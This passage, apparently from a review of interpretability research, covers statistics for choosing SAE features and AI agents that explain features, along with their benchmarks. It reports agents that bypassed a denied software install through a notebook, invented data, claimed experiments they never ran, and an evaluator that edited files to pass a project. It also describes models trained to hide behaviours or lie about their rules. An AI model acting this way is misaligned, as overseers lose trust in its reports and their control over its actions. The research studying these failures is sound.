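Searching through many features also produces false positives. If an experimenter tests 131,072 features at the 5% level and none is related to the behaviour, about 6,550 will still appear significant. If 500 are related and the test finds all of them, 93% of the significant features will be false positives.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below 0.0000004. This makes even one false hit unlikely, but it misses many real effects. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false hits among the selected features.

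The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The experimenter sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

and selects the first $k$ features, where $q$ is the tolerated share of false hits. Suppose eight features have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.041, 0.042, 0.06, 0.3 and 0.7. Without correction, five are significant at the 5% level. With $q$ = 0.05, the third p-value is below its limit of 0.019 and all later ones exceed theirs, so the procedure selects three. Bonferroni would keep only one. The standard guarantee needs the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way, which correlated features may not satisfy.

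Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a method that allows for correlated features. It creates a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the outcome. A regression then predicts the outcome from the features and knockoffs together. An irrelevant feature should get a smaller weight than its knockoff about half the time, so the number of knockoffs with much larger weights than their features estimates the number of false hits.

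Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in a Pythia-70M SAE, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. With a target of 10% false discoveries, the method selected 129 features, so about 13 could be false. Some of the other 75% may be related to sentiment but have too little evidence to be selected, though Enkhbayar concludes that they are noise or spurious correlations. The false-discovery guarantee also depends on modelling the activations with a bell curve, which fits poorly when most of them are zero. Testing only the most active features leaves out rare ones.

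These corrections address only chance correlations. In the example of two equal features, the correlation between $x_1$ and the output is real and would remain significant after any correction, but editing $x_1$ would still not change the output.

### Separate data and a fixed plan

Searching for the feature with the largest effect also tends to exaggerate that effect. If 131,072 independent features all had a true effect of zero, the largest estimate would typically be about 4.5 standard errors above zero, but the same feature's estimated effect on new prompts would average zero. Experimenters should therefore select features on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another.

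Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for evaluation, after removing ten evaluation prompts that also appeared in the selection set. Drechsel and Herbold used three sets: one to build each direction, one to choose layers and strengths, and one for the final test. Splitting individual prompts at random may not be enough when many come from one template. If "The capital of France is" and "France's capital city is" fall on opposite sides of the split, the second provides little new evidence. It is safer to keep all prompts about one country, or all prompts from one template, on the same side.

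With a dictionary of 131,072 features, an experimenter could estimate every feature's attribution on the selection prompts, ablate the top 20 on the same prompts, and keep the best five. Only those five need testing on the evaluation prompts, so a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.01 for each, instead of the 0.0000004 required if all the features were tested. If the experimenter chooses a sixth feature after seeing the evaluation results, that feature needs to be tested on new prompts.

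Trying several versions of an analysis is another form of search, so there is one more reason to settle the plan before looking at the evaluation data. Guo and colleagues report that they fixed some analyses in advance, including the ablations behind the 91–97% figure. They also predicted in advance that interactions between features would explain most of the error for large sets in at least three models, but this held only in Gemma-2-9B. They designed the comparison of feature sets and chose the "Turkish" example after seeing the overall results. The evidence that gradients predict the direction of an ablation's effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that attribution is the best way to choose features.

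## How does scaffolding let an AI agent form and test hypotheses about features?

Testing a feature properly takes many small experiments, so researchers increasingly have a language model run them. By itself, a language model can guess what a feature responds to but can't measure the feature's activation. Scaffolding is the software around the model that lets it run experiments and act on the results. In the "cat" example, the agent proposed the phrase "Copycat killer", and the scaffolding ran Gemma on it and returned the feature's activation.

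### The parts of a scaffold

Scaffolds usually consist of a set of tools, a record, a loop and a stopping rule. A tool is a function that the agent can call to run an experiment. Barez and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods can become tools. For example, an agent could train a probe for gender, then steer with the probe's direction to test whether the model being studied uses it. The tools limit which claims an agent can test. If it can only read activations, it can't test how a feature affects the output.

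The record stores hypotheses, tests and results because a model tends to lose track of early findings during a long investigation. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent that made useful observations but left them out of its final explanation in favour of more recent ones. Its explanations improved when they gave it tools for saving observations and retrieving them before writing up. Readers can also see from a full record how many explanations the agent tried.

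The agent proposes an explanation, tests it and revises it until a stopping rule ends the loop. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) states three to five hypotheses per round and stops when it submits a final one without requesting another experiment. Because the model decides when to stop, it may do so at the first good result. An agent can also stop too late. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent once reworded an explanation 45 times, trying to raise its score by 2%, without running any new tests of the feature. In other runs it found a correct explanation and then revised it into a worse one.

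### MAIA: experiments on vision neurons

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduced MAIA, an early agent that studies neurons in vision models. GPT-4V, a model that accepts text and images, writes short Python programs that call tools. It often starts by retrieving the 15 images in a large dataset that most activate the neuron. It can then generate new images, such as a bow tie on a pet and on a child, or edit existing ones, for instance by adding antelope horns to a horse. To limit confirmation bias, it can prompt a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which hasn't seen the earlier experiments, to describe what the highlighted parts of the images have in common.

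Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour, including some that respond to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges chose which of two descriptions better matched the true one. They preferred MAIA's description to an earlier one-shot method's 73% of the time, and to a human expert's 53% of the time. On real and artificial neurons, MAIA did worse with only dataset images or only generated images than with both.

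MAIA's image editor sometimes failed to remove an object when asked. An agent that doesn't notice the failure could take the unchanged activation as evidence that the object is irrelevant. MAIA also drew conclusions from small samples and still showed confirmation bias, so Rott Shaham and colleagues recommend human supervision. Its experiments edit the input image and don't intervene directly on the network's activations, so they test what a neuron responds to but not how it affects the rest of the network.

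### SAGE: several explanations of one SAE feature

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold for explaining SAE features. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a feature most and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature, and the scaffold measures the activation. GPT-5 then accepts the explanation, rejects it after repeated failures, refines it after a partial match, or keeps it and tries a different text, a response labeled "refute".

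Neuronpedia described one feature in Qwen3-4B as responding to negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't".

SAGE accepts explanations more easily than it rejects them, because an explanation can pass if texts written to fit it activate the feature. An explanation that is too narrow will pass every such test, as "*stop* after *don't*" would have done in the earlier example. A review step partly corrects this by checking that each explanation has had at least two or three tests and by suggesting negative controls. After three reviews, SAGE writes its conclusion regardless of the outcome.

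Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with Neuronpedia's on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They had a language model write sentences from each explanation and measured the fraction that activated the feature at more than half its highest known activation. SAGE scored higher in all 12 layers, with the largest gain from 0.12 to 0.67. But SAGE uses nearly the same test to choose its explanations, and the test also favours narrow ones. The correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out texts is better evidence of improvement, and SAGE's gains on it were smaller, between 0 and 0.18.

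### InterpAgent: finding the feature

Someone has to choose which feature SAGE explains. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, which can instead start from a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text". A supervisor passes the request to one agent that finds features and another that explains them.

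The first agent, FeatureFinder, works on prompts that already have group labels, such as language. It records every feature's activation on every prompt and clusters prompts with similar activations. It then tests whether each feature is more active in one group than in the others, using a rank test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A feature must also meet effect-size thresholds, including Cohen's *d* above 0.3. Finally, a language model judges whether each remaining feature is relevant and specific.

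This last step removes nearly all the candidate features. For Romance languages, the judge kept 18 of the 2,453 features selected by the statistics. Across five language families, it kept between 0.2% and 4%. FeatureFinder still selects features by correlation, so some of those it keeps may have no effect on the model's output.

### InterpAgent: explaining it

The second agent, FeatureExplainer, runs this loop:

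1. It starts with one or more explanations, for instance a one-shot description of the feature's strongest examples.
2. For each explanation, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't, and measures the activations.
3. It scores each explanation on seven metrics.
4. It ranks the explanations on each metric and averages the ranks. It also filters out any explanation that a rival equals or beats on every metric.
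5. It looks at the weakest metrics and writes new versions. A poor detection score, for example, suggests that the explanation is too broad.
6. It stops after a fixed number of rounds. It can stop earlier if the top explanation stays the same, its average rank has nearly stopped improving, and new controls reveal no more counterexamples.

Two of the seven metrics are the detection and fuzzing scores described earlier. Three measure how well the explanation fits the active texts: a language model's ratings of individual texts, its overall rating, and the similarity of text embeddings. The last two are the p-value and Cohen's *d* for the difference in activation between the two sets of texts. Both come from the same activations, so averaging the ranks counts that evidence twice. With GPT-4o mini, a whole run makes 13 model calls and costs $0.006 per feature, about 34 times as much as a one-shot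 explanation.

In one case study, the one-shot explanation of a feature was "knowledge and understanding" in texts about technology and troubleshooting. All four revised versions added that the feature responds to informal French.

This case also shows how noisy the tests are. One revision described French colloquial expressions and syntax in informal discussions about technology and troubleshooting, and had a Cohen's *d* of 2.24. Another had nearly the same content in a different order and a *d* of −0.72, so its predicted positives activated the feature less than its controls did. The difference probably comes more from the test texts than from the explanations. Testing both revisions on the same texts would make the comparison fairer.

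### When two explanations tie

FeatureExplainer flags a feature as polysemantic if at least two explanations with different meanings score well enough and none beats the others across the metrics. It then reports all of them. This avoids forcing one label onto a feature that responds to several things, but explanations can also tie for reasons other than polysemanticity.

In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's example, the tied explanations were "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies", with average ranks of 2.3 and 2.6. On the activation test, the first had a Cohen's *d* of 13.07, while the second had 0.99, with a p-value of 0.064. The medical explanation still ranked close to the coding one because the language model's ratings favoured it. The metrics therefore disagree about which explanation is right, but this isn't evidence that the feature responds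 to both topics. To show that it does, the agent would need to find that coding texts and medical texts each activate the feature reliably.

### Did the revisions help?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the one-shot explanation of each feature with the revised ones, using the same seven metrics to pick the best. They report how often a revised explanation won, and conclude that refinement consistently beats the one-shot baseline. But each feature had up to four revised explanations and only one baseline. If all five were equally good, a revised one would win 80% of the time:

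| Model writing the explanations | Features | A revised explanation won | Expected from a blind pick among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% | 80% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% | 80% |

With Claude, revised explanations won for 50 of the 60 features, compared with 48 expected from a random pick. With GPT-4o mini, the baseline won for about 37% of features, nearly twice the rate expected from a random pick. These figures don't show that a typical revision is better than the baseline, and for GPT-4o mini they suggest it is worse.

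The comparison also favours revised explanations because the metrics used to pick the winner also guided the revisions. A better test would compare the agent's single final explanation with the baseline on new texts, using a score that was not used in the loop.

InterpAgent doesn't use steering to rank explanations by default, but it can run steering as an extra check. Steering with a feature it had linked to Spanish changed a continuation of "Hello, my name is" from Michael at the University of Iowa to Carlos at the University of Costa Rica. In another demonstration, steering against a feature linked to hazardous content made Gemma less likely to refuse a related request, though the model still refused an unrelated one.

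### Making interventions compulsory

An agent may not use an intervention tool even when it has one. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent a steering tool because one-shot explanations often miss what a feature does to the output. The agent rarely used it, since steering didn't improve the detection and fuzzing scores the agent was trying to raise. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6%, slightly below the 83.8% of the one-shot method it was meant to improve on.

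*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, which requires an agent's explanation of a feature to pass both an input test and an output test based on intervention. The agent must state what activates the feature, what amplifying it promotes, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might activate on "cat" and promote words like "cute". To pass the input test, at least 80% of texts that fit the explanation must activate the feature, and at least 80% of similar texts outside the explanation's scope must leave it inactive. The output test amplifies the feature and measures how much of the increase in token logits the explanation covers, with a penalty for including tokens whose logits fell.

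The agent uses each failed test to decide which part of its hypothesis to revise, for up to ten rounds. Among features with reliable input and output explanations, 70.7% had different input and output meanings, so an agent that tested only inputs would often describe a feature incompletely. The claim about how the two meanings are connected is harder to refute, because a language model rates it from 1 to 5 and can probably find a plausible link between many pairs of topics. However, Liu and colleagues found that these ratings agreed well with those of two researchers on 40 features.

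*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) also requires the agent to test its hypothesis with an intervention, though this agent studies attention heads and MLPs. Before running the intervention, the agent must write down which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it. A refuted hypothesis stays in the record while the agent proposes another. The stronger language models usually proposed hypotheses that followed from the observations, and more of their failures came from incomplete test plans or faulty code.

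### Mechanist: a separate verification step

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) automates a larger part of the research. A user supplies a topic, and four agents handle hypotheses, experiments, verification and revision. The agents exchange files instead of sharing one conversation, so each starts with only the material it needs and an interrupted project can resume.

The hypothesis agent searches a database of about 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a larger one covering other sciences. The experiment agent turns each hypothesis into a plan and runs it, using a library of 32 methods that includes SAEs, probes, ablation and activation patching. Each method comes with code, instructions and a list of common failures. The agent runs a small check before the full experiment.

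The verification agent checks whether the data and metrics are sound and whether every reported number comes from a completed run. If the evidence supports the conclusion, it repeats the test with a different method, dataset or model. For an SAE feature, the test should ideally also be repeated on an SAE trained from another seed. If the result fails, the revision agent combines the verification agent's feedback with a review by a second language model, GPT-5.4, and sends the work back to the hypothesis or experiment stage. The process ends when the result passes or the revision budget runs out.

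In one case study, Mechanist steered Evo2, a model that generates DNA, toward sequences for proteins with more alpha helices, a common spiral structure. Mechanist searched the feature descriptions of an existing SAE, found a feature linked to helices, and amplified it. This raised the average predicted helix content from 43.8% to 56.6%, while amplifying a random feature gave 43.2%. Stronger amplification produced more helices but fewer sequences that could code for a protein, so Mechanist used the highest strength that largely avoided this problem. Supporting a steering claim requires controls like the random feature and the check on sequence quality.

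Wang and colleagues also had three systems reproduce findings from 16 interpretability papers. Each system received the claim to test but couldn't see the paper or its code. Human experts scored their use of data, design, execution and analysis. Mechanist got 83–92% on these four measures, about 9–13% above Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and 31–38% above AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research. Two language models also ranked Mechanist first, by smaller margins.

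Some of Mechanist's advantage came from knowledge of the methods. For example, it chose steering strengths on held-out data, while Claude Code used one fixed strength. AI Scientist often used up its budget on missing software and misplaced files. The scores are for each system as a whole, so they don't show how much the verification step contributed.

### How the designs differ

The systems divide the work between user, agent and checker in different ways:

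| | Who picks the question? | Are rivals kept alive? | Must it intervene on activations? | Can a separate check reject the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA | User | No fixed rule | No | No |
| SAGE | User names a feature | Yes, four at the start | No | It can only ask for more tests |
| InterpAgent | User names a topic or feature | Yes, and it reports ties | No, steering is optional | No, the ranking metrics decide |
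| DAFI | User names a feature | No, it revises one set of claims | Yes | No, its own tests decide |
| Mechanist | User names a topic, agent picks hypotheses | It can test several, each in its own experiment | Depends on the experiment | Yes, until the revision budget runs out |

None of these systems combines all the safeguards. SAGE and InterpAgent compare rival explanations but can finish without changing an activation. DAFI always intervenes but could accept the first set of claims that passes its tests, even if another set would also pass. A combined system could generate rival explanations as InterpAgent does, run DAFI's tests on each, and use Mechanist's verifier to check the winner on new texts.

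A separate checker is most useful if it can read the code and raw results as well as the agent's report. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents claiming that ablation studies were run when the code shows they weren't. The talk lists this among the failures of agents that evaluate research, so the checker's own claims need checking too.

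### Lessons from a working laboratory

The interpretability company Goodfire used AI agents in its own research for several months. Its *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes the Jupyter notebook, which runs code in small pieces and keeps the results in memory, as the most useful tool. In a notebook, an agent can load a large model once and fix an error by rerunning a few lines. With ordinary scripts, agents had to reload the model after every mistake and left behind many nearly identical files.

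Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent a fixed set of tools instead of a notebook for running free-form code. The agent already cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, and they expected free-form code to cost more and be harder to check. Fixed tools suit a routine task like explaining thousands of features, but a notebook is better for open-ended work where nobody can list the experiments in advance. A notebook also needs its own security limits. When Goodfire's agents were denied permission to install software, they sometimes ran the same command through the notebook.

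The hardest problem was judging whether a result was right. Experiments have no equivalent of software's pass-or-fail tests, and Goodfire found that agents leaned towards optimism. When a bug stopped an experiment, some agents invented data to complete the figure. Others called an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal", or highlighted the one input in 100 that worked. Agents also accepted 100% accuracy that came from errors in their own code. Goodfire expected better models to do much of this less often. In the meantime, it had a second agent review the work during or after the run. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in an experiment that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Deciding before the run what score counts as success would also help.

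Goodfire also recommends giving several agents the same open question, since they tend to try different approaches and the effort is worthwhile if one finds something useful. If they all reach the same answer, Goodfire counts that as replication, although copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Running many agents also produces more false positives, as searching a large dictionary does, so someone has to check the results. Goodfire reports that human time for this checking has become the main bottleneck.

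## How well do interpretability agents perform, and how should they be judged?

People can't check every result an agent produces, so researchers have built benchmarks to estimate how often agents are right. But nobody knows the right answer for a naturally trained model. A benchmark therefore needs a substitute, such as an expert's choice of feature or a published explanation, and the substitute may be wrong.

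### SAEScientist-Bench

In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, an agent must find the best feature for a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, among the 131,072 features of a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent writes test texts, up to 64 per request, and the software returns either the features most active on them or the activations of features the agent names. The agent can run any number of tests within an hour before submitting one feature. The 20 tasks cover two layers of the model, and each task has a reference feature, called Expert, chosen with the help of Neuronpedia.

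Tan and colleagues then score the submitted feature on texts that the agent hasn't seen. The rank score compares the feature's activation with those of all the other features. For each text about the concept, the evaluator sorts the whole dictionary by activation and notes the feature's position. If $r_f$ is the average position of the submitted feature and $r_{\text{exp}}$ is Expert's, then

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\, r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

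A feature that matches Expert scores 100. The activation score measures selectivity. It is the AUROC (the probability that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a control text does), rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100. Many controls are hard negatives, such as English sentences about Portugal.

For the steering score, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in Gemma's answers to 20 ordinary instructions. It rates answers with the feature added, answers with no intervention, and answers with a random direction of the same length added. If $T_f$ is the average rating with the feature and $C$ is the higher of the other two averages, then

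$$\text{Steering} = 25 \times \max(0,\ T_f - C)$$

The overall score is the plain average of the three. These are the results for ten agents, averaged over three runs:

| | Overall | Rank | Activation (selectivity) | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
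| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The top three agents are within a point of each other, which is less than the typical variation between runs. The best agents come close to Expert on selectivity, though the scale makes the gap look a little smaller than it is. A score of 92.91 means that about 3.5% of pairs of texts are in the wrong order, compared with about 0.5% for Expert. On steering, the best agent gets little more than half of Expert's score.

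### Why did the agents do badly at steering?

The agents could only read activations during the search, so they couldn't test how well a candidate feature steered the model before submitting it. Features that detect a concept well often have little effect on the output, as the section on choosing features showed, so we should expect a gap between detection and steering scores even from a careful agent.

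This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues also chose most of the Expert features by their activations. The agents often saw the Expert feature but picked another. Claude Opus 5 submitted it in 25 of 60 investigations, tested and rejected it in 27, and saw it without testing it in five. Differences in steering strength may also have helped Expert. The evaluator chose the strength for other features from a few trial prompts and favoured strengths that kept the text coherent, while Expert used a strength set in advance.

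Rejecting Expert wasn't always a mistake. For real estate listings, Expert's steering effect was 39 points, while two features the agents preferred reached 90 and 94. But GPT-4o judged 32.5% and 52.5% of the answers steered with those features to be broken, for instance by endless repetition. The steering score doesn't account for broken answers, so a feature can score well by making the model ramble about bedrooms and rent.

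### A good probe and a misread result

The Portuguese task shows that an agent can design a good test and still misread the result. Claude Opus 5 compared a feature's activity on a Portuguese text and its English translation, so the texts differed only in language. The feature was more active on the English, but the agent submitted it as the Portuguese feature. On the benchmark's own texts, the feature was inactive on two of the eight Portuguese sentences and active on an English one about measuring flour. Steering with it produced no Portuguese in any of the 20 answers, and its overall score was 13.9.

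GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a feature for clinical symptoms. It wrote a patient history with no symptoms, and its candidate feature had an activation of 70.25 on that text. GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible in its report, but the feature was probably responding to the format of medical notes. In both cases the agent already had the evidence to reject its candidate, so setting a rejection rule before the test would have helped more than running more tests.

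The scoring can heavily penalize a feature that steers well. GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than Expert (88.75 against 85.00), so someone who wants to make Gemma write Portuguese has no reason to prefer Expert here. But Sol's feature scored only 64.2 overall, against Expert's 95.0, because its activations were weaker. Its average position in the dictionary was 643rd, compared with 13th for Expert, which gave it a rank score of 3.97. The formula is steep near the top, and even an average position of 39th would have halved the rank score.

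### What the benchmark leaves open

All the tasks use one language model, and each has one reference feature. If feature splitting has divided a concept among several features, an agent that finds a different but equally good one can lose points on rank. Tan and colleagues also checked the Expert features on the evaluation texts when choosing them, which gives Expert an advantage on selectivity. GPT-4o is the only judge of steering.

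A single run also doesn't reliably show which feature an agent will choose. Depending on the agent, all three runs submitted the same feature on only 20–55% of tasks. Picking the run with the best steering score for each task would raise Grok 4.6's average from 31.47 to 46.00, but this requires knowing the scores. So agents sometimes find good steering features but can't tell which ones they are.

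### Grading by replication

A more common test of research agents is whether they reproduce published findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tried this with six published circuits, which are sets of attention heads and MLPs that together perform a task. One was the circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of each circuit's components and had to work out what each one does. It could inspect where a head attends, decode what an intermediate activation predicts, and patch activations between prompts. Another model call then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged which of the published descriptions each explanation matched.

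The agent made about 14 tool calls per component. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model a fixed set of results from the same tools and asked for an explanation in one pass. The agent did about as well as this baseline, and both came fairly close to the published explanations. But after a closer look, the researchers concluded that this kind of test can't show how good either system is.

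The published answers may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier work on Pythia-160M labelled one attention head a "previous-token" head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the earlier work.

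The agent may also have been trained on the paper whose findings it is asked to reproduce. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the Mary and John circuit without running any experiments, it listed individual heads and their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Memorisation is easy to miss because Claude's analysis never mentioned recognising the task and usually didn't use the paper's terms. For another circuit, Claude guessed a mechanism similar to the published one from the task alone. There are only a few well-known kinds of circuit, so an informed guess is often close.

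The researchers mixed the tool results with randomly shuffled versions to test whether the systems were using their experiments at all. Accuracy on the Mary and John task barely changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Accuracy would have stayed high if Claude had relied on memory alone, so the experiments did matter. But accuracy could have held steady up to that point either because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

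Grading only the final explanation also ignores how the system reached it. The agent wrote new prompts to test its ideas, for example by replacing the two people with a company and a client. The one-shot system couldn't do this, but it got the same credit for a correct guess.

### Swapping components

The researchers propose a test that needs no human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. An attention head has two parts, one that decides where to attend (KQ) and one that decides what information to move (OV). They swap each part separately and define the distance between heads $a$ and $b$ as

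$$\text{dist}(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(a,b)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(a,b)}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the next-token probabilities. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1.

Across five circuits, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the one-shot baseline between −0.09 and 0.02. Both scored higher than the random groupings but usually lower than the published ones. In four of the five circuits, higher-scoring groupings agreed more with the published ones. The test could therefore help someone choose among several runs of an agent when no published answer exists.

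It has serious limits, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. It covers attention heads but not MLPs. It also checks only which heads belong together, not what they do, so swapping the descriptions of two groups would not change the score. Two heads in different layers could do the same job but fail the test because they need their input in different forms.

### Circuits with known answers

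Khan and colleagues avoid memorised answers by using 84 small transformers that nobody has written papers about individually. Each one implements a short program, such as computing what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Because earlier researchers built the models from these programs, the role of each of the 163 components is known. The agent has to assign each component to one of five categories, describe its role and work out what the whole circuit does. The last row of the table comes from a separate test on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model:

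| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Circuits with the right task description | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Soundness of the test plan (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Correct roles in the Llama circuit | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Not tested |

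The category scores are less impressive than they look because 44% of the components belong to a single category. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half its code failed. Gemini was best at describing the small circuits but worst on the real one, where it often treated a component as a cause because the component's activations correlated with the answer. This result comes from only one real circuit with ten components, but it is a reason not to assume that rankings on artificial models carry over to real ones.

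Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without their fixed sequence of steps. It identified the task as often as their own agent did with the same language model (77%), but it intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it never loaded the model and inferred the task from the examples. So even when the correct answers are known, a benchmark that grades only the conclusion can give full credit to an untested explanation. The benchmark should also check that the agent ran an intervention that could have refuted its explanation.

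### Running the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, propose judging interpretability research by executing it. Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, uses Claude Code to read a project's report, inspect and run its code, repeat the experiments and test the findings on new data or another model. It then marks each item on a checklist as pass or fail. They applied it to 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by human researchers.

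In one project, an agent reported that its circuit's outputs had a correlation of 0.66 with the original model's. Repeating the experiment gave 0.72. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention, so the two figures came from different experiments. In another project, the agent concluded that its results strongly supported a hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In a third, the agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

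Human experts who used the same checklists found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, and agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checklist items. Agreement fell to about 45% when the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for projects by agents and about an hour for projects by people.

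These figures need some caution, partly because the experts were three of the paper's authors and only one reviewed each project. MechEvalAgent ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which makes false alarms more likely. If each run independently had a 10% chance of wrongly failing a sound item, the combined verdict would have a 27% chance of doing so. The experts did rate its judgments above 4.7 out of 5.

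In early tests, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files so it could pass the project, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. An evaluator can overrate results just as the agents it evaluates can, so a prompt isn't enough to make it reliable. The evaluator also missed 20 problems that people caught, including a score that was presented as an average over the full task but came from one part of it.

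### Do white-box tools help agents at all?

White-box tools, such as SAEs, use a model's activations or weights, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. An agent could explain features well and still learn only what it could have learned about the model's behaviour by talking to it. Several 2026 benchmarks test this by comparing agents with and without white-box tools.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests, and to avoid admitting them. An agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied passages for the target model to continue. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

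SAEs did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation. For one version of these models, the agent discovered the scepticism in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed it towards the topic. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can reveal useful evidence without helping the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. In a model that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never looked for hardcoded answers. In other cases, agents ignored a useful tool or followed false leads from a noisy one.

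The results also depend on how researchers trained the target model. White-box tools helped somewhat with models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but on average they lowered the agent's performance on models trained more strongly against confessing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model states its planted bias and how well a black-box agent uncovers it. A tool tested only on models that readily state their bias could therefore look useful merely because it makes them more likely to do so.

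Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, control for this directly. They trained 720 small Gemma models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as violating a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining. An agent saw ten decisions, with or without the output of a tool, and had to predict others. This is its accuracy:

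| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient-based relevance scores | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features with descriptions | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

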